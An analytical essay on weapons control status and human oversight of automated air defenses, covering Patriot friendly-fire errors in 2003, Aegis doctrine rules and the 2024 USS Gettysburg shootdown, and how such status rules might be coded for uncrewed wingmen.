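With f = 1/20,500, N = 41,000 and M = 9, this is 2 / (2 + 9), or 18%. If Iraq had fired 900 such missiles and Patriot had engaged them all, the same error rate would have made only about 0.2% of engagements wrong. To reduce the share of wrong engagements to 1% in the actual war, f would have had to be about 1 in 450,000, or about 22 times lower.

The error rate per observation was lower still. The Defense Science Board counted about 60 Patriot fire units. If every sortie had passed every unit, there would have been about 2.5 million chances to make a mistake, and two errors would be a rate of less than one in a million. The true number of chances must be smaller, because most aircraft never came near most batteries, but the board also put it in the millions. Probably no peacetime test could detect errors this rare.

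I would not lean heavily on the exact rate, since it rests on two events.

Based on two events, a standard 95% interval for the rate of wrongful shots runs from about one in 170,000 sorties to one in 5,700. Even at the lowest rate in that range, the wrongful share would have been about 3%.

Ten of the eleven engagements were against tracks that the system had classified as ballistic missiles, and nine of those ten were correct. The eleventh was against a track classified as an anti-radiation missile, and it was wrong. One case is weak evidence, but it suggests that a commander could reasonably allow automatic fire at one class of target and require a person's consent for another.

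The two errors also differ in the harm they do. Bertuccelli notes that a missed missile might kill thousands, while a wrongful shot at an aircraft would kill fewer than ten. If a missed missile kills 1,000 people and a wrongful shot kills two, the threshold in the previous section implies that firing does less harm whenever the probability of a real missile exceeds about 0.2%. The 2003 record for ballistic missiles is far above that threshold. The 18% figure therefore shows that a few more seconds of checking would have been valuable whenever the crew had them to spare, but not that automatic fire against ballistic missiles was a mistake.

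### Operators trained to trust the system

Hawley traces why the crews did not check more to decisions the Army made long before the war. His early studies suggested that automatic mode was unsuitable against aircraft because the software handled unusual or ambiguous situations badly. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it advised against using that mode.

The 1991 Gulf War changed this because crews now had to stop ballistic missiles. Early in the air war, computers directed the batteries' fire and soldiers had no part in the decision, according to GulfLINK's *False Alarms and False Targets*, a Defense Department account. Signals from friendly radars, jammers and communications systems produced false targets, and Patriot units later switched to a manual mode in which operators decided when to fire. Even so, Hawley recalls that the Army came home very pleased with Patriot, relied more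 on automatic mode, and reduced its crews' training and experience.

Operational tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified tracks. Hawley found that developers never fully fixed the problem and that operator training did not cover it. Crews learned drills by rote, in a culture that emphasized "trusting the system without question". Hawley calls the result automation misuse, meaning that operators rely on a system more than its performance justifies.

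Hawley had warned the Army about automatic mode in 1992, so he has some stake in this explanation. But the British board and the Defense Science Board also found that the Army had trained operators to trust the system, and the British board added that crews had no training in recognizing false alarms.

More conscientious operators would not have solved the whole problem. A person who monitors a reliable system usually has almost nothing to do, but must notice a rare error and correct it within seconds. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defense center, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley concludes that people are very poor at this kind of supervision, and that an automatic system with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automatic.

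He would keep automatic mode, because a large salvo of ballistic missiles could overwhelm operators who had to approve each shot, and crews who trust the software too little can also get people killed. He argues that crews need to learn from experience when to trust the software, which takes far longer than learning how to operate the controls.

### The fixes and their results

Some units kept putting their launchers on standby after the war. The Army then replaced this workaround with a feature called Weapon Safe, which Hawley describes in Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* (2011). Under Weapon Safe, the system cannot engage a track until an operator explicitly consents. This has the same effect as standby, without the risk that readying a launcher might fire it. Of all the fixes, it deals most directly with the F/A-18 accident. It would have done less to prevent the Tornado shootdown,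 because the Patriot crew might well have consented.

The Army also tried to give the operators who consent to engagements a better picture of the situation. It upgraded the software and added a fire coordination center to the battalion's command post, because it believed two people in a van could no longer manage engagements alone. Hawley, whose team took part in a 2006 field test, reports that friendly fire and the conditions that lead to it, such as dropped or wrongly matched tracks, were still "all-too-frequent". Training for the test had gone badly, so it is hard to tell how much of the problem came from the new equipment.

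Training was harder to change than software. Hawley's team and the Army's air defense school ran a demonstration in which expert operators coached crews through difficult cases, with good results. Units could get the additional training equipment afterwards, but the Armed Forces Journal article reports little follow-up on the teaching method, which the team considered most important. The Army's personnel system also kept moving operators to other jobs before they became proficient.

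By 2017, trainees were practicing situations like those of 2003 and learning to question the computer's labels. But Hawley wrote that similar incidents still occurred in tests of new software, especially when events departed from the script. In its fiscal 2017 report, the Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, still recommended that the Army test Patriot in joint exercises with large numbers of different aircraft.

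## Aegis: prewritten firing rules and the captain's control

Hawley's main complaint about Patriot was that its automatic mode is nearly all-or-nothing. Aegis, the combat system on US Navy cruisers and destroyers, gives a crew finer control because the ship's officers write rules in advance for particular kinds of track and switch each rule on or off as the situation changes. The captain remains responsible for what the ship fires at. In December 2024, the captain of one Aegis cruiser decided to fire at two friendly jets.

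The Navy automated its air defenses because attacks had become too fast to handle manually. CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), by the former deputy defense secretary Robert Work, traces the change to the kamikaze raids off Okinawa in 1945. Young's *Comparison of Combat System Architectures for Future Surface Combatants* (1992) explains that ships later needed computers for the continuous calculations that coordinate a radar with a guided missile. Aegis grew out of late-1960s studies of how to stop more dangerous antiship missiles, and it entered service in 1983.

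The U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021) describes a single automated system that covers every step "from detection to kill". Its radar automatically finds and tracks more than 100 objects at a time. The system's core is a computer-based element called command and decision, which combines what the ship knows about each track. Faults in that element may have contributed to the 2024 shooting.

### Doctrine statements

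The Navy calls these prewritten rules "doctrine," a word that elsewhere in the armed forces means the contents of official manuals. Each doctrine statement is an if-then rule. The "if" part sets limits on a track's speed, height, heading, range and identity. The "then" part sets the system's reaction, which can go as far as firing a missile. Once an operator switches a statement on, the computer checks tracks against it and reacts to any that fit.

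*MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a Navy specification for ships' combat system manuals, refers to a "doctrine management function" that crews use to insert doctrine by hand, adjusting and selecting the system's automated reactions to threats. The specification also calls for a volume of information to help crews develop doctrine for their own ship. It covers Navy combat systems in general, so some details may differ on Aegis ships.

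Much less is public about what real statements contain. An enemy who knew the speeds and heights that trigger a ship's missiles could plan an attack to avoid them, so the Navy has good reason to keep the numbers secret. Outsiders can therefore study the form of the rules but can't judge whether a particular ship's rules are sensible.

### Manual, semi-automatic and automatic

*MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)* lists manual, semiautomatic and automatic modes. Broadly, in manual mode people move the engagement from one step to the next, and the other two correspond to Patriot's modes of the same names. Aegis may divide these modes more finely than the general specification does.

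Doctrine statements let a captain set different rules for different threats. A captain might let the system react automatically to a fast missile flying just above the waves but require a person's consent for anything that could be an aircraft. The 2003 record suggested a similar division for Patriot.

An operator can prevent an engagement by switching off the statement that would trigger it. Once an engagement has started, the crew can break it off, and a senior officer can order a cease fire or hold fire. Work adds that Aegis and Patriot can return quickly from automatic operation to human control, which he considers especially important when friendly aircraft are nearby.

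The missile system also runs its own check before any launch, according to *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, a Station HYPO essay by Kevin Eyer, a retired Navy captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers. The system automatically sends an IFF challenge in Mode 5, an encrypted form that only friendly units can answer. A valid answer blocks the launch, but this check does not prevent a launch if no answer comes back. It therefore protects a friendly aircraft only while the aircraft's transponder, the ship's receiver and the software between them are all working.

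### One statement, two tracks

Suppose a cruiser is guarding an aircraft carrier, and its officers write the following statement. All the numbers are invented.

*If a track is within 30 kilometers of the ship, below 300 meters, faster than 700 kilometers an hour and heading within 10 degrees of the ship, and its label is not "friendly", then engage it automatically.*

The first track is an antiship cruise missile, 25 kilometers away and 20 meters above the sea. It is flying straight at the cruiser at 950 kilometers an hour and is labeled "unknown". It meets every condition, so the system fires. The missile would have reached the ship in about 95 seconds, and firing automatically saves the part of that time a person would have spent deciding.

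The second track is a fighter returning to the carrier. It is also 25 kilometers away, flying at a height of 250 meters and 750 kilometers an hour. The carrier lies just beyond the cruiser, so the fighter is heading almost directly at the cruiser. It meets the conditions for range, height, speed and heading, and only the label "friendly" keeps the system from firing. If the fighter's IFF replies stop reaching the computer and the label changes to "unknown", the system fires, even though the fighter is flying as before.

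The officers could make the fighter safer by raising the rule's minimum speed to 800 kilometers an hour. The rule would then not apply to this fighter, whatever its label, but it would also exclude a cruise missile flying at 750. Jets and cruise missiles overlap in speed and height, so no choice of numbers separates them completely. The officers could also choose a semi-automatic response, which would require an operator to approve both shots. The operator would need a way to tell the two tracks apart without relying on the label.

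### When the status and the statements disagree

A weapons control status reaches the ship as an order to people, but the computer acts on its active statements, so someone must make the statements match the order. The most important condition to check is identity. "Not friendly" matches weapons free, under which a ship may fire on unknown tracks. For weapons tight, the condition would have to be "hostile". For weapons hold, the statement must be switched off or limited to attacks on the ship itself.

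The table shows what happens when each status is combined with two kinds of automatic statement. Neither kind tests whether the track is attacking the ship.

| Status in force | Statement covers all tracks not labeled friendly | Statement covers only hostile tracks |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons free | The two agree | The crew must engage unknown tracks by other means |
| Weapons tight | The system may fire at unknown tracks, which the status forbids | The two agree |
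| Weapons hold | The system may fire at unknown and hostile tracks that are not attacking | The system may fire at hostile tracks that are not attacking |

A mismatch is more dangerous to friendly aircraft when the commander tightens the status than when the commander loosens it. If the commander loosens the status and a ship keeps its old statements, the ship responds more slowly to some real attacks but breaks no rule, because a status permits fire without requiring it. If the commander tightens the status and the old statements remain, the system may take a shot that the commander has just forbidden. This could happen without anyone aboard disobeying on purpose. For example, an officer could acknowledge "weapons tight" over the radio while a statement written for weapons free stayed active.

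Checking the rules also takes more work in a larger force. Four ships with six active statements each have 24 rules to check whenever the status changes, and each ship may have written its rules differently. It is unclear whether Aegis software or the crew compares the active statements with the status. A warning when they conflict would be useful, since the mistake is easy to make and hard to see from another ship.

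A firing rule can follow weapons tight exactly, engaging only tracks labeled hostile, and still fire on a friendly jet. This would happen if a separate identification rule labeled aircraft that send no transponder signal as hostile and the jet's transponder were broken.

### The shooting of 22 December 2024

The cruiser USS Gettysburg was defending the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea when it fired two missiles at F/A-18s returning to the carrier. One jet was lost, but both crew members ejected and survived. When the Navy released its investigation almost a year later, it blamed too little joint training, poor cohesion across the strike group and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser (U.S. Fleet Forces Command, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations*, 2025). Forceful backup means speaking up, insistently if necessary, when a colleague is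 about to make a mistake.

Most of what the public knows comes from journalists' accounts of the 152-page report. The report was the most heavily redacted of the four the Navy released together, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025).

Gettysburg was responsible for the strike group's air defense but had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group. Before deploying, the group cut a planned ten-day joint exercise at sea to two days because there were too few refueling ships. On the night of the shooting, the Truman's aircraft attacked Houthi targets in Yemen. Gettysburg had taken no part in planning the strikes, and members of its watch team did not understand when the jets would leave or how they would return, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment*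 (2025).

The Houthis struck back sooner than the crew expected. Fabey's *Investigations highlight mishaps of USS Harry S Truman deployment in Red Sea* reports that ships and aircraft spent several hours defending the group. They shot down two antiship cruise missiles and two attack drones, a US official told The War Zone for *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)*. Commanders also reassigned some of the strike jets to air defense, which surprised Gettysburg's captain enough that he called his superiors to voice concern. As a result, more friendly jets were in the air, and for longer, than the cruiser's crew had planned for.

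At about the time the defending jets received orders to return, the watch was changing over in the cruiser's combat information center, the room from which the crew fights the ship. The crew had also reduced radar coverage for a helicopter that was landing on the cruiser. The ship's IFF system and the radar on the airborne warning aircraft overhead were both malfunctioning. The returning jets appeared on the cruiser's screens as unknown tracks, and the watch team mistook them for cruise missiles. According to Marine Corps Times, observers on the cruiser believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed.

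Gettysburg fired its first missile at 11:25 p.m. GMT on 21 December, which was 22 December in the Red Sea. The jet's crew watched it climb and assumed it was aimed at a drone, then saw it turn toward them and ejected. About a minute later the cruiser fired at a second jet. That pilot lit the afterburners and tried to outrun the missile, which passed one or two aircraft lengths behind. The cruiser also targeted a third jet but did not fire.

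### Why the jets did not look friendly

IFF and Link 16 should each have been able to identify the jets as friendly, but both had been unreliable for weeks. Link 16 had failed for about three hours that evening, and IFF had several intermittent faults, including stale replies and Mode 5 replies that did not appear on the display. The ship had not properly reported these failures up the chain of command. The people on watch did not know that IFF was out, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

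This last failure may have been the most damaging. A crew that believes its IFF is working will treat a missing reply as evidence of an enemy, but would disregard it if they knew the IFF was broken. The investigators described an "expectation and false belief" that the two systems were in order. The crew needed a separate indication that the equipment was faulty.

Eyer gives a more detailed explanation in Station HYPO, but it deserves some caution because he wrote it before the Navy released its findings, using information from people who knew parts of the story. He says the cruiser's command and decision software had faults that the Navy had not disclosed to the ship. Three types of message sometimes got stuck in the software: Mode 5 replies, electronic warfare reports, and the Link 16 messages in which aircraft give their own position and identity. The jet also may not have been transmitting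 on Link 16 at the time.

Eyer also describes two operators who correctly identified the jet as friendly. One received a valid Mode 5 reply from it, but the ship then reduced its radar coverage for the helicopter, and when the radar picked up the jet again, somebody labeled it an incoming missile. The other recognized the jet from its radar emissions and reported this by pressing a button instead of speaking, but the report got stuck in the software. The published findings do not confirm either episode, but they list faults in the handling of both IFF and Link 16 identity messages.

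If Eyer is right about the software, the ship's separate means of identification were less independent than they looked. In a hypothetical case where three checks each miss a friendly jet 5% of the time, all three would miss the same jet once in 8,000 cases if they failed independently. If all three depended on one program that stalled 1% of the time, they would all miss it about once in 100 cases. In general, adding another source of identification helps much less when its reports pass through the same faulty software.

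The Aviationist also reports that no mechanical failures contributed to the shooting, which is hard to reconcile with its own description of the IFF malfunction. "Mechanical failures" may exclude faulty software, or the investigators may not have considered the malfunction decisive.

### The captain's decision

The investigation attributed the decision to shoot to the captain. It found the decision "neither reasonable nor prudent" and wrong given all the information available to him. It also found that he had low situational awareness and that his team could not help him regain it. The Washington Times (2025) reports that "multiple data points" should have shown that the aircraft were friendly.

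The captain had reason to be afraid, because cruise missiles had attacked the group that same night. If a missile that got through would kill 100 sailors and a mistaken shot would kill two aviators, then under the earlier formula firing does less harm than not firing whenever the chance of a real missile is above about 2%. A captain using that threshold might fire at a track that was very probably friendly. But the formula leaves out the option of checking first, and even a low threshold does not justify skipping another check when there is time for one. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025) reports the investigators' finding that people on watch across the strike group had the information and the time to prevent the shooting.

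Marine Corps Times reports that the captain was relieved of his post in January 2025, but The Washington Times reports that he left it after a standard two-year tour. The Navy took what it calls accountability actions but has refused to publish them.

### Almost five minutes without an order

The strike group's staff aboard the carrier could also have stopped the shooting. The staff's lawyer was among the first to notice a problem, seeing friendly symbols on what the group had identified as a cruise missile. A voice on the radio then said, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain, who was overseeing the fight for the group's admiral, gave no order to break off the engagement, hold fire or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report.

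A prompt order would probably have come too late for the first jet. It might have prevented the second launch about a minute later, which the investigation found the admiral should have stopped. The shooting was over within five minutes. The cruiser held fire on the third jet without being ordered to, and the published accounts do not explain why.

The War Zone reports that the cruiser's crew ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire. According to Eyer, someone on the carrier announced over the air defense radio circuit that the jet was friendly, but not forcefully enough to be heard through the noise. For a cease fire order to work, someone who knows the aircraft is friendly must have the authority to give the order, a clear channel, and a listener who acts on it.

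A hold fire order would have required the cruiser's crew to stop the second missile in flight if possible, but it is unclear whether anyone tried. The Washington Times reports that the missile "deactivated before impact". The jet's crew said they saw the missile's motor burn out as it kept following them. Both accounts could be true, and neither shows that anyone on the cruiser aborted the missile.

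Eyer calls the arrangement between the carrier and the cruiser "command by negation," meaning that subordinates act on their own while the strike group's commander watches and overrules them when necessary. Automatic mode works the same way, with silence counting as consent. On this night the subordinate was an experienced officer rather than a computer, and the supervisor still reacted too slowly.

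### Which status was in force

Neither the Navy's public summary nor the detailed accounts in The War Zone, Marine Corps Times and Task & Purpose report the weapons control status that night, which doctrine statements were active, or what mode the ship was in. The repeated references to the captain's decision suggest that the system did not fire automatically, but an active doctrine statement could still have influenced how the tracks appeared to him.

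Eyer comes closest to giving a weapons control status. He writes that the group was under air warning red and that ships in this situation must kill anything "not positively identified as friendly". This matches the definition of weapons free, but he does not use the term, and he seems to be describing how ships generally fight under attack, not a particular order. A red warning also does not by itself loosen the status.

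As with Patriot, even weapons hold would have allowed the shots if the crew believed missiles were coming at the cruiser. A stricter status might still have slowed the crew down. Under weapons tight, someone would first have had to identify the tracks as hostile, giving anyone with doubts another chance to object.

### A human decision and a false identity

Part of the problem with Patriot in 2003 was that its software could fire while its operators did little more than watch, whereas on Gettysburg a captain with a full watch team decided to fire. The incident still resembled the loss of the Tornado because, in both cases, a crew that expected missiles mistook a friendly jet for one, received no IFF reply and fired.

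A human decision is a useful safeguard only to the extent that the person has information the computer lacks or uses information better. Gettysburg's captain depended on a tactical picture that the ship's systems had distorted, and investigators criticized the crew for relying too heavily on those systems. Others around the strike group had better information, but it did not reach him in a form that changed his mind. Requiring a pilot's consent for each shot by an uncrewed wingman would have the same weakness if the pilot saw only the wingman's label for the target. A second sensor, or hearing from someone with a different view, would add more protection than a second person looking at the same screen.

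The Gettysburg incident also doesn't show that more automation would have been worse, since working software might have prevented the shooting. If Eyer's description of the Mode 5 check is correct, a valid reply would have blocked the launch no matter how convinced the captain was that the aircraft was a threat. The missing reply caused the automated safeguard to fail and contributed to the failure of the human one. Work, in a CNAS paper, makes a similar argument about the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed all 290 people aboard. He attributes that mistake to overloaded human commanders and argues that better automated processing of the data might have prevented it.

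Uncrewed wingmen would also be subject to such firing decisions. In February 2024, a German warship in the Red Sea mistakenly fired on a US MQ-9 Reaper drone, and the missiles missed only because the ship's radar system malfunctioned, according to Business Insider. A wingman returning through a defended area would depend on its IFF replies and Link 16 messages at least as much as a crewed jet, since it has no pilot to radio in.

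### Repairs and retraining

The Navy found that the IFF problem extended beyond Gettysburg and beyond cruisers. A Navy officer told reporters that it existed "across the board" and that more than 30 surface warships had taken part in the sustained fighting in the region. Between the shooting and December 2025, the Navy spent over $55 million to correct deficiencies in the Aegis system. The officer said the software repairs were still under way, and the published accounts do not list which faults the Navy had fixed.

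The Navy's surface warfare development center leads 15 new training initiatives, The War Zone reports. The admiral who oversaw the investigation recommended sending the report to dozens of Navy units and commands so they could change their own policies and practices. A new Office of Warfighting Advantage is supposed to incorporate the lessons of such mishaps into future training.

These measures address both the technical and human sides of the failure, though the public can't judge how well. Better software should reduce the number of friendly jets that appear as unknown tracks. Training could teach watch teams to report broken equipment, question an unexpected missile and keep repeating a warning until somebody answers. But exercises can't easily reproduce the hardest part of the problem, which was the combination of faults, fatigue, a change of watch and a recent attack. A senior Navy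 official told reporters that he could not say "with full confidence" that the service had addressed everything that could happen, according to Breaking Defense.

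## Giving an uncrewed wingman a status: software, tests and proposals

On an Aegis ship, an officer who hears "weapons tight" can check whether the active doctrine statements match the order. An uncrewed wingman has no officer aboard, so its designers have to turn each status into software before takeoff. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote the definitions for trained people, who fill in much of what the wording leaves out.

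### Which labels count, and where

Western data links carry labels between friendly and hostile, such as "suspect" and "assumed friend". On a strict reading, a suspect is not hostile, so a wingman under weapons tight must not fire on it. A programmer who grouped suspects with hostile tracks would loosen the status without a commander's order. Under weapons free, a strict reading would let the wingman fire on an assumed friend, because it has not been positively identified as friendly.

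Designers also have to decide which label a wingman should follow when its own radar gives one and the crewed fighter or Link 16 gives another. A cautious designer would let any "friendly" label block a shot, but then one faulty or deceived sensor could keep the whole flight from firing. Labels also need an age limit, because the trouble Gettysburg had with stale IFF replies could recur on a wingman.

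A requirement for "95% confidence" means little unless it states what the figure measures and what mix of traffic it assumes. It could mean the share of aircraft that a classifier labels correctly, or the share of its "hostile" labels that are correct. Suppose a classifier is right 95% of the time, both about hostile aircraft and about all others. If half the unidentified aircraft in the area are hostile, 95% of its "hostile" labels are correct. If only one in twenty is hostile, half of those labels are wrong, because out of 2,000 aircraft the classifier correctly flags 95 of the 100 hostile ones and wrongly flags 95 of the other 1,900.

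The label matters most at long range, where nobody can check it by eye. Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* describes combat beyond visual range as the next step for AI systems that already routinely fly mock dogfights at close range.

A status also needs to specify, in a form software can read, which weapons and types of target it covers, where it applies, and when it starts and ends. If the wingman and its target are in areas with different statuses, the safe choice is to apply the stricter one. The Air Force is already working on software for handling zones. In an Air Force briefing, *Mission Systems ASE Architecture Review Board*, Liu and Noble (2026) list "geozone management" among their flight-test objectives for the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA), the government-owned standard for the wingmen's software. They do not say whether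 the zones would affect weapons.

Weapons hold allows a shot on the order of the proper higher authority, but it is not obvious that a fighter pilot who is also under weapons hold has the authority to give an uncrewed wingman that order. The software would need a list of whose orders to engage it should accept, which depends on who holds that authority.

### Self-defense with nobody aboard

The right of self-defense applies under every weapons control status, but the reason for it is weaker for an uncrewed wingman, because shooting at an apparent attacker would save an airframe and not a pilot's life.

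Under the earlier formula, if a mistaken shot and a missed attacker would each destroy one crewed aircraft, firing does less harm than holding fire once the probability of a real attack exceeds 50%. If losing a wingman counts for a hundredth as much as killing a friendly pilot, the threshold is 99%. With that weighting, an uncrewed aircraft should hardly ever fire on its own judgment to save itself. It could turn away instead, and if that failed, the Air Force would lose an aircraft but no pilot.

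One good objection is that the wingman is there partly to protect the crewed fighter, so losing it may expose a pilot. This suggests a lower threshold for firing when the target is attacking the crewed fighter. Another is that an enemy who learned that wingmen never shoot back under weapons hold could shoot them down at little risk. A commander could respond by loosening the status once the enemy started doing this.

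Whatever the threshold, the software needs measurable signs of an attack, such as a radar locking on, a missile launch, or an aircraft closing head-on. A missile launch is fairly clear evidence. The other two also happen when friendly fighters join up or come home, and such overly broad criteria contributed to the deaths of the Tornado's crew. The designers must also choose what the wingman shoots at. Firing at the attacking jet does not stop a missile already on its way, although it may force the jet to turn and stop guiding the missile.

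### The rule in pseudocode

This version of the rule forbids firing on neutral aircraft unless they attack or someone with authority orders the shot, rather than relying on the rules of engagement alone to protect them.

```
may_fire(target, weapon):
    if "hold fire" is in force                        -> no
    if the rules of engagement forbid the shot        -> no
    if there is a "cease engagement" on this target   -> no
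    if target is attacking me or what I may defend    -> yes
    if there is a valid order to engage this target   -> yes
    if target is friendly or neutral                  -> no

    status = strictest status in force now for this
             weapon and type of target, at my position
             or the target's position

    if status is free                                 -> yes
    if status is tight and target is hostile          -> yes
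    otherwise                                         -> no

engage(target, weapon):
    if may_fire(target, weapon) is yes: aim and prepare
    just before release, check may_fire again
    release only if the answer is still yes
```

The order of the lines is a choice. With "hold fire" at the top, a wingman is not allowed to defend itself during an emergency stop. If the self-defense line came first and the software mistook a friendly jet for an attacker, the wingman could keep shooting at the jet even after someone called "hold fire" to stop it.

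As in the earlier table, a "yes" means only that the wingman may fire. Somebody also has to write rules for whether firing is wise, which of several wingmen should fire, and how many missiles to use.

### Four wingmen and one unknown track

Suppose a fighter pilot has four wingmen under weapons tight when an unknown aircraft appears 70 kilometers from wingman 4. The aircraft is heading straight for wingman 4 and closing at half a kilometer per second. The pilot gives no orders about it.

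Wingmen 1 and 2 run the pseudocode above. Wingman 3 runs another company's version, which checks permission when it starts to prepare a shot but not again before release. Wingman 4 runs the pseudocode too, but its attack test treats any aircraft not labeled friendly as an attacker if that aircraft closes head-on to within 50 kilometers. Preparing a shot takes ten seconds. For simplicity, every order and label reaches all four at once, though real data links are slower and less reliable.

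| Time | Event | Wingmen 1 and 2 | Wingman 3 | Wingman 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Unknown track appears under weapons tight | May not fire | May not fire | May not fire |
| 20 s | A controller labels the track hostile | Start to prepare | Starts to prepare | Starts to prepare |
| 25 s | The commander orders weapons hold | Still preparing | Still preparing | Still preparing |
| 30 s | Preparation ends | Check again and do not fire | Fires | Checks again and does not fire |
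| 40 s | The track is 50 km from wingman 4 | Do not fire | Its missile is in flight | Fires its prepared missile in self-defense |

Fifteen seconds after the commander ordered weapons hold, two missiles are in the air. Wingman 3 fired one, breaking the rule because a line of code was missing. Wingman 4 fired the other in accordance with its own rule, and whether that shot was right depends on a number somebody chose months earlier. Only a hold fire order could still stop either missile, and only if the missile can receive commands.

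If the controller had never relabeled the track, wingmen 1, 2 and 3 could never have fired, so the change to weapons hold would not have affected them. Wingman 4 would still have fired, because its attack test accepts unknown tracks. But it would not have fired until 50 seconds, because it would have started to prepare only when the track came within 50 kilometers.

### What a pilot adds under the same order

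Four human pilots given the same orders might also have held fire after the controller's label arrived, even though weapons tight then allowed them to shoot. One pilot might wonder why an enemy would fly alone and straight toward four armed aircraft. Another might remember from the morning briefing that a strike group was due back around then. Any of them could ask the controller, "Are you sure?", which takes a few seconds and sometimes makes the controller look again.

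Programmers could imitate part of this by making a wingman request confirmation whenever there is time or whenever two sensors disagree. It would be much harder to supply context that nobody entered as data, such as a remark in a briefing or the hesitation in a controller's voice. A pilot can also notice when an order makes no sense in a situation its author didn't foresee, while the rule above returns an answer either way.

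But pilots and crews do not always use these abilities. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado did not doubt the symbol on its screen, and Gettysburg's captain fired even though people around him had better information. Fear contributed to both decisions. A wingman's software has no fear and no life to lose, so designers could make wingmen wait longer for certainty than any pilot would.

### Who authorized the missiles in the tests

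Five recent tests provide some evidence of how much of this decision the armed forces have given to software. In four of them, an uncrewed jet fired a missile.

| Date | Aircraft | Target | Who authorized the use of weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Turkish Kizilelma | A target drone, for one of two missiles | Not stated |
| December 2025 | Australian MQ-28 | A jet-powered target drone | Not stated |
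| July 2026 | US YFQ-44A | Simulated | An operator ordered the engagement |
| October 2026 | US YFQ-44A directed by an F-22 pilot | Simulated combat tasks, no missile | Not stated |
| November 2026 | US YFQ-42A | Simulated | Not stated for this shot |

The clearest public account is of the July test, which the Air Force announced on the 15th. In *YFQ-44A Fury ‘Fighter Drone’ Has Fired Its First AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile*, Trevithick (2026) quotes Mark Shushnar, an Anduril vice president, describing the sequence. The aircraft took off from Edwards Air Force Base in California, and Anduril's Lattice software received a target track. An operator then ordered the aircraft to engage the target, and it fired an AIM-120 "as instructed". Shushnar called this a beyond-line-of-sight strike.

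A spokesperson said in Air Force Times' *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A* (2026) that the missile was inert and the target was digital. The test is therefore good evidence that an operator's order can travel through the software to the missile, but it is hardly any evidence about identifying targets, because testers assign a simulated target's identity.

The YFQ-42A fired its first AIM-120 in November over the China Lake range in California, also at a digital target (D'Urso, 2026, *YFQ-42 Vengeance Becomes First CCA to Fire AMRAAM from Internal Weapons Bay*). *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile* (Rogoway, 2026) quotes the Air Force on earlier flights with inert weapons, which checked that the aircraft carried out "operator commands" precisely. That suggests the same arrangement as in July, but neither article identifies who approved the shot.

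In October, an F-22 pilot gave "high-level tactical directives" to a single YFQ-44A, and its autonomy software turned them into maneuvers and simulated combat tasks (D'Urso (2026), in *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time*). Such a directive could be "patrol here" or "attack that group". In the second case, if the software picks targets within the group, part of the decision to fire has moved to the software, even though a person gave the order.

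The foreign tests used real targets. Trevithick reports that the Kizilelma launched two Turkish-made Gökdoğan missiles, one of them at a target drone, and that the Australian MQ-28 hit an Australian-made Phoenix target with an AIM-120. Breaking Defense (2026) calls the Australian target "fighter-class". These tests show that an uncrewed jet can launch a missile at a real aircraft, but that ability was not the doubtful part of giving it a status. Neither source reports whether a person approved each launch or software fired under limits set beforehand.

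### Two official descriptions of the July shot

The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* says that the aircraft "will not autonomously employ weapons" and that only a human operator may decide to release any weapon.

General Dale White, who oversees the Air Force's critical major weapon programs, described the tests differently. Trevithick quotes him as saying these aircraft can carry out the weapon employment sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters".

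The two statements are compatible if White meant only the steps after a person has chosen the target and approved the shot. The software would then fly the aircraft into position, prepare the missile and release it. Patriot's semi-automatic mode divides the work similarly, and Shushnar's account of the July test fits this reading best. But White's phrase could also cover a pilot who sets limits in advance and lets the software decide when to fire, or even choose the target. That would be close to a weapons control status and hard to reconcile with the Air Force's promise.

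A status could be useful even if a person approves every shot. The designers would replace each "yes" in the pseudocode with "ask the operator", so the status could block a shot but not authorize one. Under weapons tight, for example, the wingman would refuse an ordinary request to fire on an unknown track, such as one a pilot made by tapping the wrong symbol on a tablet. A pilot with the authority to order that shot would need some deliberate way to say so.

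This policy would not require the Air Force to give software any new power over weapons, but a wingman would also have to request permission to fire in self-defense. A pilot with a few seconds to answer might not respond in time, so some wingmen would be lost that could have defended themselves. By the 99% threshold above, those losses may well be acceptable.

### Free, tight and hold in a wargame

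It is unclear whether the Air Force plans to give its wingmen the three states. Trevithick and Rogoway do not mention a weapons control status in their accounts of the two US firings.

The commercial wargame *Command: Modern Air / Naval Operations* uses the three states as software settings. The computer fires weapons for the player's units, and the player controls this by setting each unit's weapons control status to free, tight or hold, as WarfareSims' *New in v1.07* explains. Under free or tight, the player can then add limits by type of target, number of weapons per salvo and maximum range for automatic fire.

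WarfareSims explains the reason for these extra settings with the example of a carrier group under missile attack. The escorts shoot down incoming missiles at long range. If a missile comes within five nautical miles of the carrier, the carrier fires its own short-range weapons in self-defense, even if an escort has already aimed a missile at the same target. This is one crude way to define being under attack, since it depends only on the target's type and distance.

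The game also separates what a unit knows about a contact from how it treats ambiguous targets. CommandLua's *Data Types*, a scripting reference for the game, lists five levels of knowledge about a contact, from "unknown" through its general type to a precise identification. A different setting controls how units treat ambiguous targets, and one option is to ignore them. A wingman might need the same separation, because its sensors could identify a track as a certain model of fighter without establishing whose it is, since several countries, including friendly ones, may fly that model.

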